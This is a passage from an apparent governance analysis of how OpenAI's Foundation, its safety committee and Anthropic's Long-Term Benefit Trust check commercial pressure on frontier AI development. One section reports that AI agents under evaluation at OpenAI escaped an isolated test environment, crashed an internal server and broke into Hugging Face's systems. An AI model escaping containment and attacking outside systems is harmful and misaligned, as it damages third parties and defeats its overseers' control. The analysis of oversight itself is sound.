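With a $50 million cap, the shareholder bears his full share of the loss but gets none of the gain, so he has a financial reason to veto a feature that would benefit both the company and the public. With a $5 million cap, he has no financial stake in the decision, and even a slight concern for others would lead him to support the feature.

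The example is sound, but the $50 million cap would also turn the shareholder against a rushed launch with the same odds and the same effect on the company's value. A cap near the expected payout discourages all gambles, including the reckless ones it was meant to stop. The cap also matters less if the investor has no veto, as under OpenAI's old structure, where the nonprofit's board had formal control.

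The stronger practical objection is that a cap on returns raises the cost of capital. Venture funds expect most of their investments to fail and rely on a few enormous successes to cover the losses, and a cap limits what they earn from those successes. Employees may also prefer a competitor's uncapped shares or ask for higher salaries.

### Pressure that no legal form removes

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes a broader criticism than Weiss's point about strategic investors. It extends Hart and Zingales's idea of "amoral drift" from takeovers of listed companies to private AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both limited the power of ordinary shareholders, but the chapter argues that the greater danger comes from employees and technology suppliers who hold large stakes in the company's future profit and are hard to replace.

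Salaried employees and suppliers who are owed money usually want a stable company that can keep paying them. Shares give them a reason to accept more risk, because they profit if a bold strategy succeeds. Investors valued OpenAI at $80 billion in a sale of employees' shares in February 2024, up from $29 billion the year before. Its staff could also find other jobs quickly, so they had less to lose if a risky strategy failed. OpenAI could not replace the shares with cash, because start-ups seldom have enough.

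Staff and suppliers have enough informal power to put pressure on a board. Researchers can threaten to resign, and a cloud company can threaten to withhold computing power. A PBC's legal duty binds its directors but not its staff or suppliers. The chapter gives this as a reason to doubt that PBC status would have helped OpenAI's nonprofit board in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days. The chapter describes its account of those events as partly speculative. Employees who wanted Altman back may have been protecting their shares, or they may have trusted his judgement more than the board's, and the chapter has no evidence that separates the two motives.

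The chapter suggests giving employees more shares after three years if the company met safety targets and avoided accidents, and fewer if it did not. Someone would have to measure safety, and the chapter favors an outside body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust over a board that might drift from the mission. Three years may be too short, since some dangers could take much longer to appear, but few recruits would accept a longer wait for their pay.

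The company could also borrow money on terms that reward it for pursuing the mission, and use the money to pay staff and suppliers in cash. It would not have to repay one type of bond if it met its social goals. Another type would carry low interest but turn into shares, reducing everyone else's stake, if the founders abandoned the mission. Both types need lenders who will accept a lower return for the sake of the mission, and there are probably too few of them to finance a frontier AI developer.

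### Who can enforce a mission in court

In a PBC, only shareholders with a large enough holding can ask a court to enforce the directors' duty to balance competing interests. A nonprofit parent adds a public enforcer, the state attorney general, who can sue the nonprofit's directors for breaching their duties to its charitable purpose. Usually, the only others who can sue them are fellow directors. The attorney general has no such role over a standalone PBC, which is a good reason to keep a nonprofit parent above a PBC.

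Attorneys general have limited resources and many charities to supervise. Their enforcement is often weak and infrequent, according to a study by the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg that Weiss cites. But attorneys general do act in prominent cases. Those of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring and attached conditions before allowing it.

Donors are not usually among the people who can sue. But a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, reached a jury. He filed it in a federal court in California in August 2024, after withdrawing an earlier suit in a state court. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Musk sued Microsoft only for aiding and abetting the breach of trust,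 according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026).

Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the 2025 restructuring. He also sought damages of about $150 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, or $134 billion, according to the headline of The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations came without conditions and that he was trying to sabotage a competitor to xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023.

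On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022, respectively. Musk said he did not understand the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023, but OpenAI replied that he should have known much earlier because he had been so close to the company.

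Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's advisory verdict. Because the claims were filed too late, the jurors did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The ruling is therefore not an approval of OpenAI's conversion, and future donors cannot use it as a precedent for challenging a conversion.

Relying on the courts to protect a mission creates a timing problem. A company usually drifts from its mission in small steps, and someone who sues after the first step may have little evidence of harm. If she waits until the change is obvious, the time limit for suing may have passed. A mission guardian with a right to regular information and a veto can object before the company acts.

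Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He could not appeal immediately because the trial had covered only part of the case, and his competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still before the judge. On May 19 he asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary written after August 10, reports that she had not yet done so and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. xAI's appeal in the same court concerns a separate trade-secrets lawsuit. In July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute between Musk and OpenAI.

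## Putting a nonprofit or foundation in control

Unlike Musk, the OpenAI Foundation can object before the company acts. The Foundation is the nonprofit that began as OpenAI in 2015, and it controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. Both have the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. The October 2025 restructuring gave the Foundation strong formal powers, but it is much less certain that it has the independence and information to use them well.

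### What the Foundation controls

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company's shares, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held 47%. With 26% of the votes, the Foundation could lose any ordinary board election. It controls the company through OpenAI's Class N shares, which nobody else holds.

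According to a memorandum that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI, while the Foundation holds these shares, its board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or a material part of its assets, issue more Class N shares, or amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder. It also needs approval to create new shares that vote on directors, except for some Class B shares, such as those it issues to pay for an acquisition.

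The Foundation has some power over every decision on which mission and profit conflict most sharply, but each power has a gap.

| Decision | The Foundation's power | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model | Its safety committee can demand safeguards or stop the release | The contract that gives the committee its approval right is not public |
| Pause training | Its safety committee oversees the safety of model development | The memorandum mentions stopping a release but not stopping training |
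| Change the mission or sell the company | Written approval | Nearly all the people who would approve also sit on the company's board |
| Replace the chief executive | Indirect, through the directors it appoints | The chief executive sits on the Foundation's board |

The other shareholders' one power over the board is to remove directors. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, the group behind the open letter against the restructuring, reports that this takes a two-thirds vote of shareholders. The other shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, which is three people on a board of nine. If each share carries one vote and the threshold applies to all shares, holders of about 90% of the shares outside the Foundation, including Microsoft, would have had to vote together at closing. The Foundation would then choose the replacements,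 so shareholders can remove directors for putting the mission first but cannot install their own.

The Foundation can also give up control, since the memorandum lets its board decide when, "if ever", to part with the Class N shares. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or a charter amendment that materially weakens the Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to study the plan at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement doesn't give the attorney general a veto, so one who objected would have to go to court.

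### The rule that only the mission counts

OpenAI's charter removes a PBC's usual balancing duty for decisions on safety and security issues. In these decisions, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

This rule can change a decision even for a board that already cares about the public. In the version of the delay example where users also gain $8 billion, a mission board would release the model because the total gain of $11 billion exceeds the $10 billion of expected harm. OpenAI's directors would have to leave out the company's $3 billion profit, and the harm would then exceed the remaining $8 billion of benefit.

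Money could still influence the decision, because revenue pays for research and a director could argue in good faith that a company short of cash cannot ensure that AGI benefits anyone. The mission doesn't always favour caution either. Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that a future with broadly distributed power is safer, and the company has suggested that releasing AI widely is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who shares that view could approve a risky release without considering shareholders.

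The rule also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it decides this, as Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in a later review. Ordinary balancing applies to all other decisions, even those that matter a great deal to the mission. The group gives lobbying as an example, and access to the technology is probably another. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* describes a December 2026 memo in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company would sometimes build new capabilities for paying customers before it could offer them to everyone. He argued that the revenue would help make those capabilities cheaper and more widely available. Directors may weigh shareholders' interests when they judge such a policy, although it bears directly on whether AI benefits all of humanity.

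### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's most direct power over model releases is through its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) listed Altman among its first members, but he has since left. In September 2024, a board resolution gave the committee authority to oversee the safety and security of model development and deployment.

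The 2025 memorandum keeps the committee in the nonprofit and requires a contract that gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand safeguards or stop a release even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. This matters because executives usually write such limits before anyone knows what the next model can do.

The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. The current chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees but cannot vote, and he receives everything the company's directors receive about AI safety.

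### Why two states could demand these terms

Unlike an ordinary company, OpenAI could not rewrite its charter without asking a state official whether the new terms served the public, because its assets belonged to a charity. In Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere.

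OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have given the nonprofit a minority stake and a programme of charitable grants, but no control of the company. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October, and her office hired lawyers and an investment bank to examine the deal. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI, the company announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. Both attorneys general could have sued to stop the restructuring, and OpenAI had little time for a long court case because a $6.6 billion funding round depended on completing the restructuring.

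In return for these terms, the attorneys general agreed not to object. California made its agreement on the assumption that the information OpenAI supplied was accurate, and neither side can end it without the other's consent. Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available every six months.

*Built to benefit everyone* calls OpenAI's new structure the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry. Not For Private Gain considers it much better than the December 2024 plan but worse than the structure it replaced. Until 2025, the mission came before profit in every decision, and OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. The new structure gives the nonprofit no special rights over AGI beyond its powers over directors and safety.

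OpenAI also agreed to keep its 2018 charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's legal charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The promise is not in the legal charter, so Not For Private Gain concludes that it does not legally bind the company.

### The Foundation gains when the company grows

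The Foundation's shares give it money for grants, and by September 2026 Not For Private Gain put their value at close to $200 billion. The shares also give the Foundation a financial interest in the decisions it is meant to check. In the delay example, holding the model back costs the company $2.6 billion, of which the Foundation would bear about $0.7 billion. A director could describe that loss as money the Foundation can no longer spend on curing diseases.

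A warrant, a right to receive more shares later, adds to this interest. The Foundation will receive significant additional shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The exact terms are not public, but such a threshold rewards bold strategies. Suppose a cautious strategy would make the shares eight times as valuable, while a faster one would make them either four or twelve times as valuable, with equal chances. Both strategies produce the same average price, but the warrant pays out only if the faster one succeeds. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant could bias the safety committee towards speed.

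*AI Governance*, an essay by the venture capital fund Variant, makes a broader criticism: the body that controls OpenAI also profits from it. The fund recommends that founders separate control from financial gain. This would remove a financial temptation, but a controlling body with no stake in the company's earnings has little reason to keep it well run, as Hansmann's theory of ownership predicts.

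Others thought the Foundation's stake was too small. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that fair compensation for what the nonprofit gave up would have left it with more than half of the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI answered that the warrant could raise the Foundation's stake. A larger stake would slightly increase the Foundation's control over the board, because with more than a third of the votes it alone could block the removal of a director. It would also increase the Foundation's financial interest.

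### Two delayed models

The best evidence that the safety committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information before the final review had caused delays in many other cases. He said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

Kolter's court testimony describes the committee using the powers set out in the memorandum. But the public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. The committee has existed since 2024, so the delays may have come before the restructuring. Executives may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for short delays that did little harm to the company. Refusing to release a finished model while a competitor was gaining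 customers would be a much harder test.

The committee also needs a standard for its decisions. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. It last updated the framework in April 2025, so the document doesn't reflect the split between the Foundation and the company or the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached the "critical" level of capability. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had placed its Astra model at that level for cyberattacks without first publishing an update. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework and add safeguards, and it had slowed some training in the meantime. Without a written standard, committee members have to judge safeguards that the company's staff are still developing.

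### Who helps the committee

All the committee's members are part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff to help them oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to run its grant programmes. As of September 2026, it also had no chief executive.

At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said the company is the part of OpenAI that does research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. It makes sense to keep safety research inside the company, where researchers have access to the models and can fix what they find. But the committee's job is to check that work, and it would struggle to notice errors if it relied entirely on the people who made them.

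The Foundation could solve this problem itself. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the staff, technology and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. If the committee has no staff of its own, the Foundation's board either decided that the committee doesn't need any or didn't ask for them.

Outside experts may now fill part of the gap. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. The committee would gain most if these assessors reported to it directly, because executives then couldn't delay or soften a worrying result.

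### Nearly the same people on both boards

At the time of the restructuring, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said the overlap would avoid "fragmented governance" and help the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards see the company's internal reports and don't have to negotiate with a second group before acting. This reduces the bargaining costs that Hansmann describes.

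But the overlap weakens the main power that the Class N shares give the Foundation, which is supposed to dismiss company directors who neglect the mission. A director on both boards would have to recognise his own failure and vote to remove himself, or persuade colleagues to remove him for decisions they had made together. The directors owe different duties on each board, and the memorandum requires yearly training on keeping those duties separate, which the company's own chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers.

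The attorneys general also required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026, the Foundation added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to its board, but both also joined the company's board (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain objected that both men run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

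Paul Christiano became the second nonprofit-only director on September 9, seven weeks before the deadline. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the Safety and Security Committee and attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. In his government job, he is to recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

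Christiano's appointment adds expertise, and he seems unlikely to reassure the public for the company's sake. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He added that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour it can verify from outside.

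California's memorandum says that one "current" director would serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to this role. Both phrases suggest moving someone off the company's board. OpenAI instead added a new person and left the dual directors in place. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment published about a year after the restructuring, accepts that this met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards, so Kolter and Christiano cannot win a Foundation vote without support from some of the nine. An eleven-member Foundation board would need six nonprofit-only directors to dismiss company directors without votes from directors who sit on both boards.

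Some directors also have business ties that could affect their judgement. The *Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares. It also reports that Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI, and that Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI. A stake in a supplier does not prove that a director put it ahead of the mission. But outsiders have little assurance that anyone examined these ties strictly, because the memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent and lets the board itself decide which directors qualify.

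### The Hugging Face incident as a test of oversight

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee's clearest power is to stop a release, but that power did not help because the harm happened while the models were still being tested.

Not For Private Gain uses OpenAI's own account to list several points at which staff could have prevented or limited the attack. On June 27, the people responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning was not running on these evaluations.

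Directors are bound by the rule that only the mission counts, but engineers and managers made these decisions. The rule could have influenced the decisions only if someone had taken the problem to the board or the committee. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether it approved the way OpenAI tested these models. After the attack, OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation. That is the right body to do so, but if it knew about the warning signs beforehand, it would also be examining its own conduct.

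Not For Private Gain rates the company as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule because of this and other incidents. The evidence shows that noncompliance is possible but doesn't establish it. Staff may have continued the tests to avoid slowing the company down, or they may have misunderstood what the agents were doing. Only the first explanation would suggest that commercial pressure displaced the mission.

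Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. He blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had taken thorough and transparent steps to understand and correct the models' behaviour, and that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem all the major AI laboratories face, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention when models misbehave.

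The suit relies on public nuisance and on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta could also bring such claims against a company with no nonprofit parent. Because OpenAI has one, he can ask a court to hold the Foundation's directors to their duty to the mission. To do that, he would need to know what the directors had been told and how they responded. The memorandum promises his office timely information about OpenAI's operations, but the office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

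### The missing report and the planned listing

The company must publish a report at least once a year showing its progress towards the mission. This is stricter than Delaware's PBC statute, which requires a report only every two years, and only to shareholders. OpenAI had published no such report by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. The first anniversary of the restructuring passed on October 28, and no report seems to have appeared by early December. The memorandum sets no date for the report, so OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of the year.

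A useful report would answer questions that the Foundation's formal powers leave open. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to disclose when the committee has delayed a model or demanded safeguards, the committee's staff numbers and budget, and when the committee learned of each safety incident. It also calls for OpenAI to publish the contract that gives the committee its approval right. OpenAI could answer these questions while withholding technical details that would help attackers.

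The report has become more urgent because OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public. It filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026. In a September interview, Altman ruled out a listing that year, and executives have been looking at 2027. In late November, bettors on the prediction market Kalshi saw about a 28% chance that OpenAI would officially announce an offering by June 2027, and a 50% chance by October, according to Teleborsa's *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027* (2026). Taylor has said only that OpenAI will "obviously consider" a listing, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*.

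Listing OpenAI's shares would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Class N rights last as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares. A listed OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company under stock exchange rules and would not need a majority of independent directors, but the memorandum requires one anyway. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive the offering. This confirmation would also help investors, who need to know before they buy that a nonprofit can stop the company from releasing its main product.

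Commercial pressure is likely to grow before the listing. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, and it has signed up for about $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Its annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion in October and November, nearly 20% below its internal forecast. In his December memo, Brockman called revenue the company's most important business metric and told staff to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission". If the committee holds back a model now, the company will lose more, and more visibly, than it would have when Kolter testified.

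### Foundation-owned companies outside AI

A nonprofit that controls a large business is unusual in the United States but familiar in Denmark. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, which is publicly traded and was for a time Europe's most valuable company. The foundation holds about 28% of the equity but 77% of the votes, through a class of unlisted shares that it cannot sell. Its articles require it to keep control.

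The OpenAI Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation own similar fractions of their companies, so Novo Nordisk is weak support for Variant's argument that a guardian should have little financial interest in the business. A clearer difference is that the OpenAI Foundation's board may give up its Class N shares, while the Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles forbid it to give up voting control. A designer who wants lasting nonprofit control should copy that restriction, although doing so would make mistakes in the original design harder to correct.

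The Novo Nordisk case also shows that a foundation can use its votes to replace a company's directors even when its own representatives are not a majority of the board. In 2025, the foundation and the board disagreed about how many directors to change, and the foundation replaced much of the board. It made its own chair, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, chair of the company as well. Other shareholders could not have outvoted the foundation, even if they trusted the departing directors' judgement more. The dispute was about the leadership of a drug company under commercial pressure, so it is weak evidence of whether a foundation would give up profit for its mission.

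Variant summarises research by Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen on how such companies perform. Foundation-owned companies earn about the same accounting profit as comparable investor-owned ones, take less risk and survive markedly longer. This is evidence against the fear that a company will decline if nobody can take it over. It is weaker evidence for putting a foundation in charge of a frontier AI developer, for several reasons:

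- Founders choose which companies to leave to a foundation, and they may choose those that were already stable and profitable. Some of the longer survival would then come from the companies and not from their owners.
- A company also survives longer if its owner refuses to sell it. Survival in this sense doesn't show that the company served its customers or the public better.
- The findings concern profit, risk and survival. They do not measure whether foundations protected outsiders from harm.
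- A mature company can pay for much of its growth from its profits. A frontier AI developer has to keep raising very large sums from investors, who may object to control they can never buy.

The lower risk is the finding most relevant to AI safety, but it could help or hurt safety. A cautious owner might delay a dangerous model, or it might fall behind rivals that take less care.

A charitable owner can also try to end the arrangement it was set up to preserve. The Hershey Trust controls about 81% of the votes in the chocolate company Hershey with only about 8% of its shares. In 2002, the trust tried to sell the company to diversify its investments. No other shareholder had the votes to prevent this, and Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to block the sale. The company stayed independent, and in 2016 its board unanimously rejected a $23 billion offer from the snack company Mondelez.

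## Letting independent trustees choose directors

The Hershey Trust tried to sell Hershey because too much of its wealth depended on one company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot have that motive, because it owns a single share, which the trustees cannot sell and which gives the trust no claim on the company's money. The trustees therefore avoid the financial temptation that the OpenAI Foundation faces with its 26% stake. The share mainly lets them elect directors. They have fewer powers than the Foundation, because they have no direct say over a model release or a sale of the company.

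### A trust with one share

When it closed a funding round in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create a new class of shares, Class T, and gave all of them to the Trust. The shares let the Trust elect and remove some of the company's directors but generally give it no vote on other shareholder matters.

The Class T shares originally carried a very small financial claim, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers involved in the design. The Trust's current share carries no financial claim, so the trustees don't gain from it when Anthropic prospers or lose when Anthropic loses customers because of a delayed model.

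The Trust is a purpose trust whose trustees, like Anthropic's directors, must see that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission. This duty is looser than OpenAI's rule that directors may consider only the mission when deciding on safety. Anthropic's trustees can give some weight to investors' losses even when choosing directors who will judge whether a model is safe.

Under the trust agreement, the Trust's terms can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have owned a large enough part of it for long enough. The holding period makes it harder for a hostile investor to buy shares and sue right away. Most of those who can take the trustees to court are people the trustees are supposed to keep in check. Members of the public cannot enforce the terms, although the mission is for their benefit.

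Anthropic designed the Trust for five trustees, with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and elect new trustees themselves. Investors therefore cannot fill the Trust with their own candidates, and the trustees can drop an inactive colleague within a year. But if the whole group became too close to management, the election rules would give outsiders no way to replace it. Fried and Reiter's objection to self-appointed mission guardians applies here.

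### From one director to a majority

The Trust could elect one director in 2023, and that number was to rise as Anthropic reached time and fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years in any event.

The Trust's early choices included Jay Kreps, who joined the board in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. It added that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board. This was more than a year before the deadline.

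Outsiders could not easily tell which directors Anthropic was counting as Trust appointees. The company did not say who had appointed the former White House official Chris Liddell when he joined the board in February 2026. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first took the April announcement to mean that the Trust had chosen Liddell. He later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting its president, Daniela Amodei, as a Trust appointee.

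In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) offers a simpler explanation based on the company's charter before the listing. Holders of common shares elected two directors, whom loops identifies as Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive. Holders of voting preferred shares, the type that start-up investors usually buy, elected one, Yasmin Razavi. The Trust elected the other four, so by elimination Liddell was one of its choices. This fits the April announcement, but outsiders should not have to deduce who elected a director of a company like Anthropic.

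Directors elected by the Trust held a majority for less than six weeks. Kreps left the board on May 22, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other shareholders, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie. The Trust had not filled the seat by October 7.

Anthropic redesigned its voting structure during this period. The first draft of its listing documents left control with the Trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft added Class F, a single share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Press reports of the plan appeared in September, while Kreps's seat was empty. If the board had split over the plan, the Trust's three directors could not have outvoted the others.

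They may have supported the plan, and the trustees could have restored their majority by appointing a fourth director. Even so, a mission guardian should not leave a seat empty for more than four months while the company is rewriting the rules about who controls it. A designer could give trustees a deadline for filling vacancies or have them choose a substitute in advance.

### The seventh seat

Reports differ on how much of the board the Trust has controlled since the listing. A Reuters article, which The Standard ran as *Who controls powerful AI?*, reported that the Trust controls a majority of the seats, meaning at least four of the seven. But Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects only three directors by itself. It also nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that director requires the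 consent of the board's nominating committee.

The two accounts are compatible if the seventh seat is one of four Class T seats but has an extra condition. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, supports this. It describes the Class T directors as a majority of the board but notes that one of their seats is "trickier" than the others. On this reading, the Trust controls three seats alone and shares control of the fourth. The details of the consent rule are less certain, because they come only from Head Topics.

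| Seats | Who filled them before the listing | Who fills them now |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The Trust | The Trust |
| One, the seventh seat | The Trust | The Trust nominates; the nominating committee must consent |
| Three | Common shareholders (two) and voting preferred shareholders (one) | Voting shareholders, among whom the founders hold 50.1% of the votes |

On this reading, the Trust gave up sole control of the deciding seat when Anthropic listed. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because the Trust seems to have been party to an unpublished voting agreement that could already have limited its choice.

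Head Topics expects the founders to control the nominating committee. Reuters reports that Daniela Amodei sits on it, which the exemption for controlled companies allows. Reuters attributes Anthropic's exemption to the Trust's power over the board, while The Legal 500 links it to the founders' share. If Reuters is right, the Trust's own power allows a founder to help decide whether to accept the Trust's seventh nominee.

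The seventh director will probably be someone both the trustees and the founders can accept. The trustees could not remove her for disagreeing with them unless the committee consented, and the founders could not remove her with their votes alone. That protection might make her a fair judge of a close question, but the Trust could not count on her support.

The founders could also refuse every nominee. If six directors were present and split evenly, the Trust's three could block proposals but not pass their own. They could not even block proposals if the chief executive's casting vote still applied after the listing. A designer who wants shared control of a deciding seat should therefore include a way to break a deadlock, such as letting the trustees fill the seat alone if the committee has rejected two qualified candidates.

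### What the Trust cannot do

When former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became a trustee, Anthropic described the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. In its listing documents, the company said that neither the Trust nor its trustees have authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Both descriptions can be true because the Trust's influence depends on the directors it chooses and the advice it gives.

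The Trust therefore cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The board would have to do it. If all seven directors attended, the three whom the Trust elects alone would need one more vote, most likely from the seventh director. The trustees cannot dictate how any director votes, since a director owes her duties to the company, not to the people who elected her. They can only replace her afterwards.

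These limits have reassured investors. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Trustees who have to work through directors are less likely to remove a chief executive suddenly, but the same limits would also slow them if they had good reason to act quickly.

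In the delay example, suppose the trustees learn that executives plan to release the model immediately. They cannot forbid the release, but they can advise the board and management to wait and ask the directors they elected to raise the matter. If those three directors disagree with them, the trustees can replace all three, but the new directors would still need a fourth vote. Anthropic could also release the model before the trustees found suitable candidates. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee could stop the same release itself.

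Before the listing, Anthropic's charter required the company to give the trustees advance notice of certain actions, such as a transfer of most of its shares or of a sufficiently capable model. loops presumes that the purpose was to let the Trust prevent such actions through its directors. Advance notice helps trustees who can act only through directors, but only if it comes early enough for them to replace those directors. A designer could also require notice of every major release, and forbid the company to go ahead until a set number of days had passed.

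The Trust is better suited to disagreements that last for years. If directors repeatedly approved risky releases, the trustees could choose different directors, and a chief executive who expected this might become more careful. The trustees would have to notice the pattern, though, and they would depend on the company for most of their information.

### Changing or ending the Trust's powers

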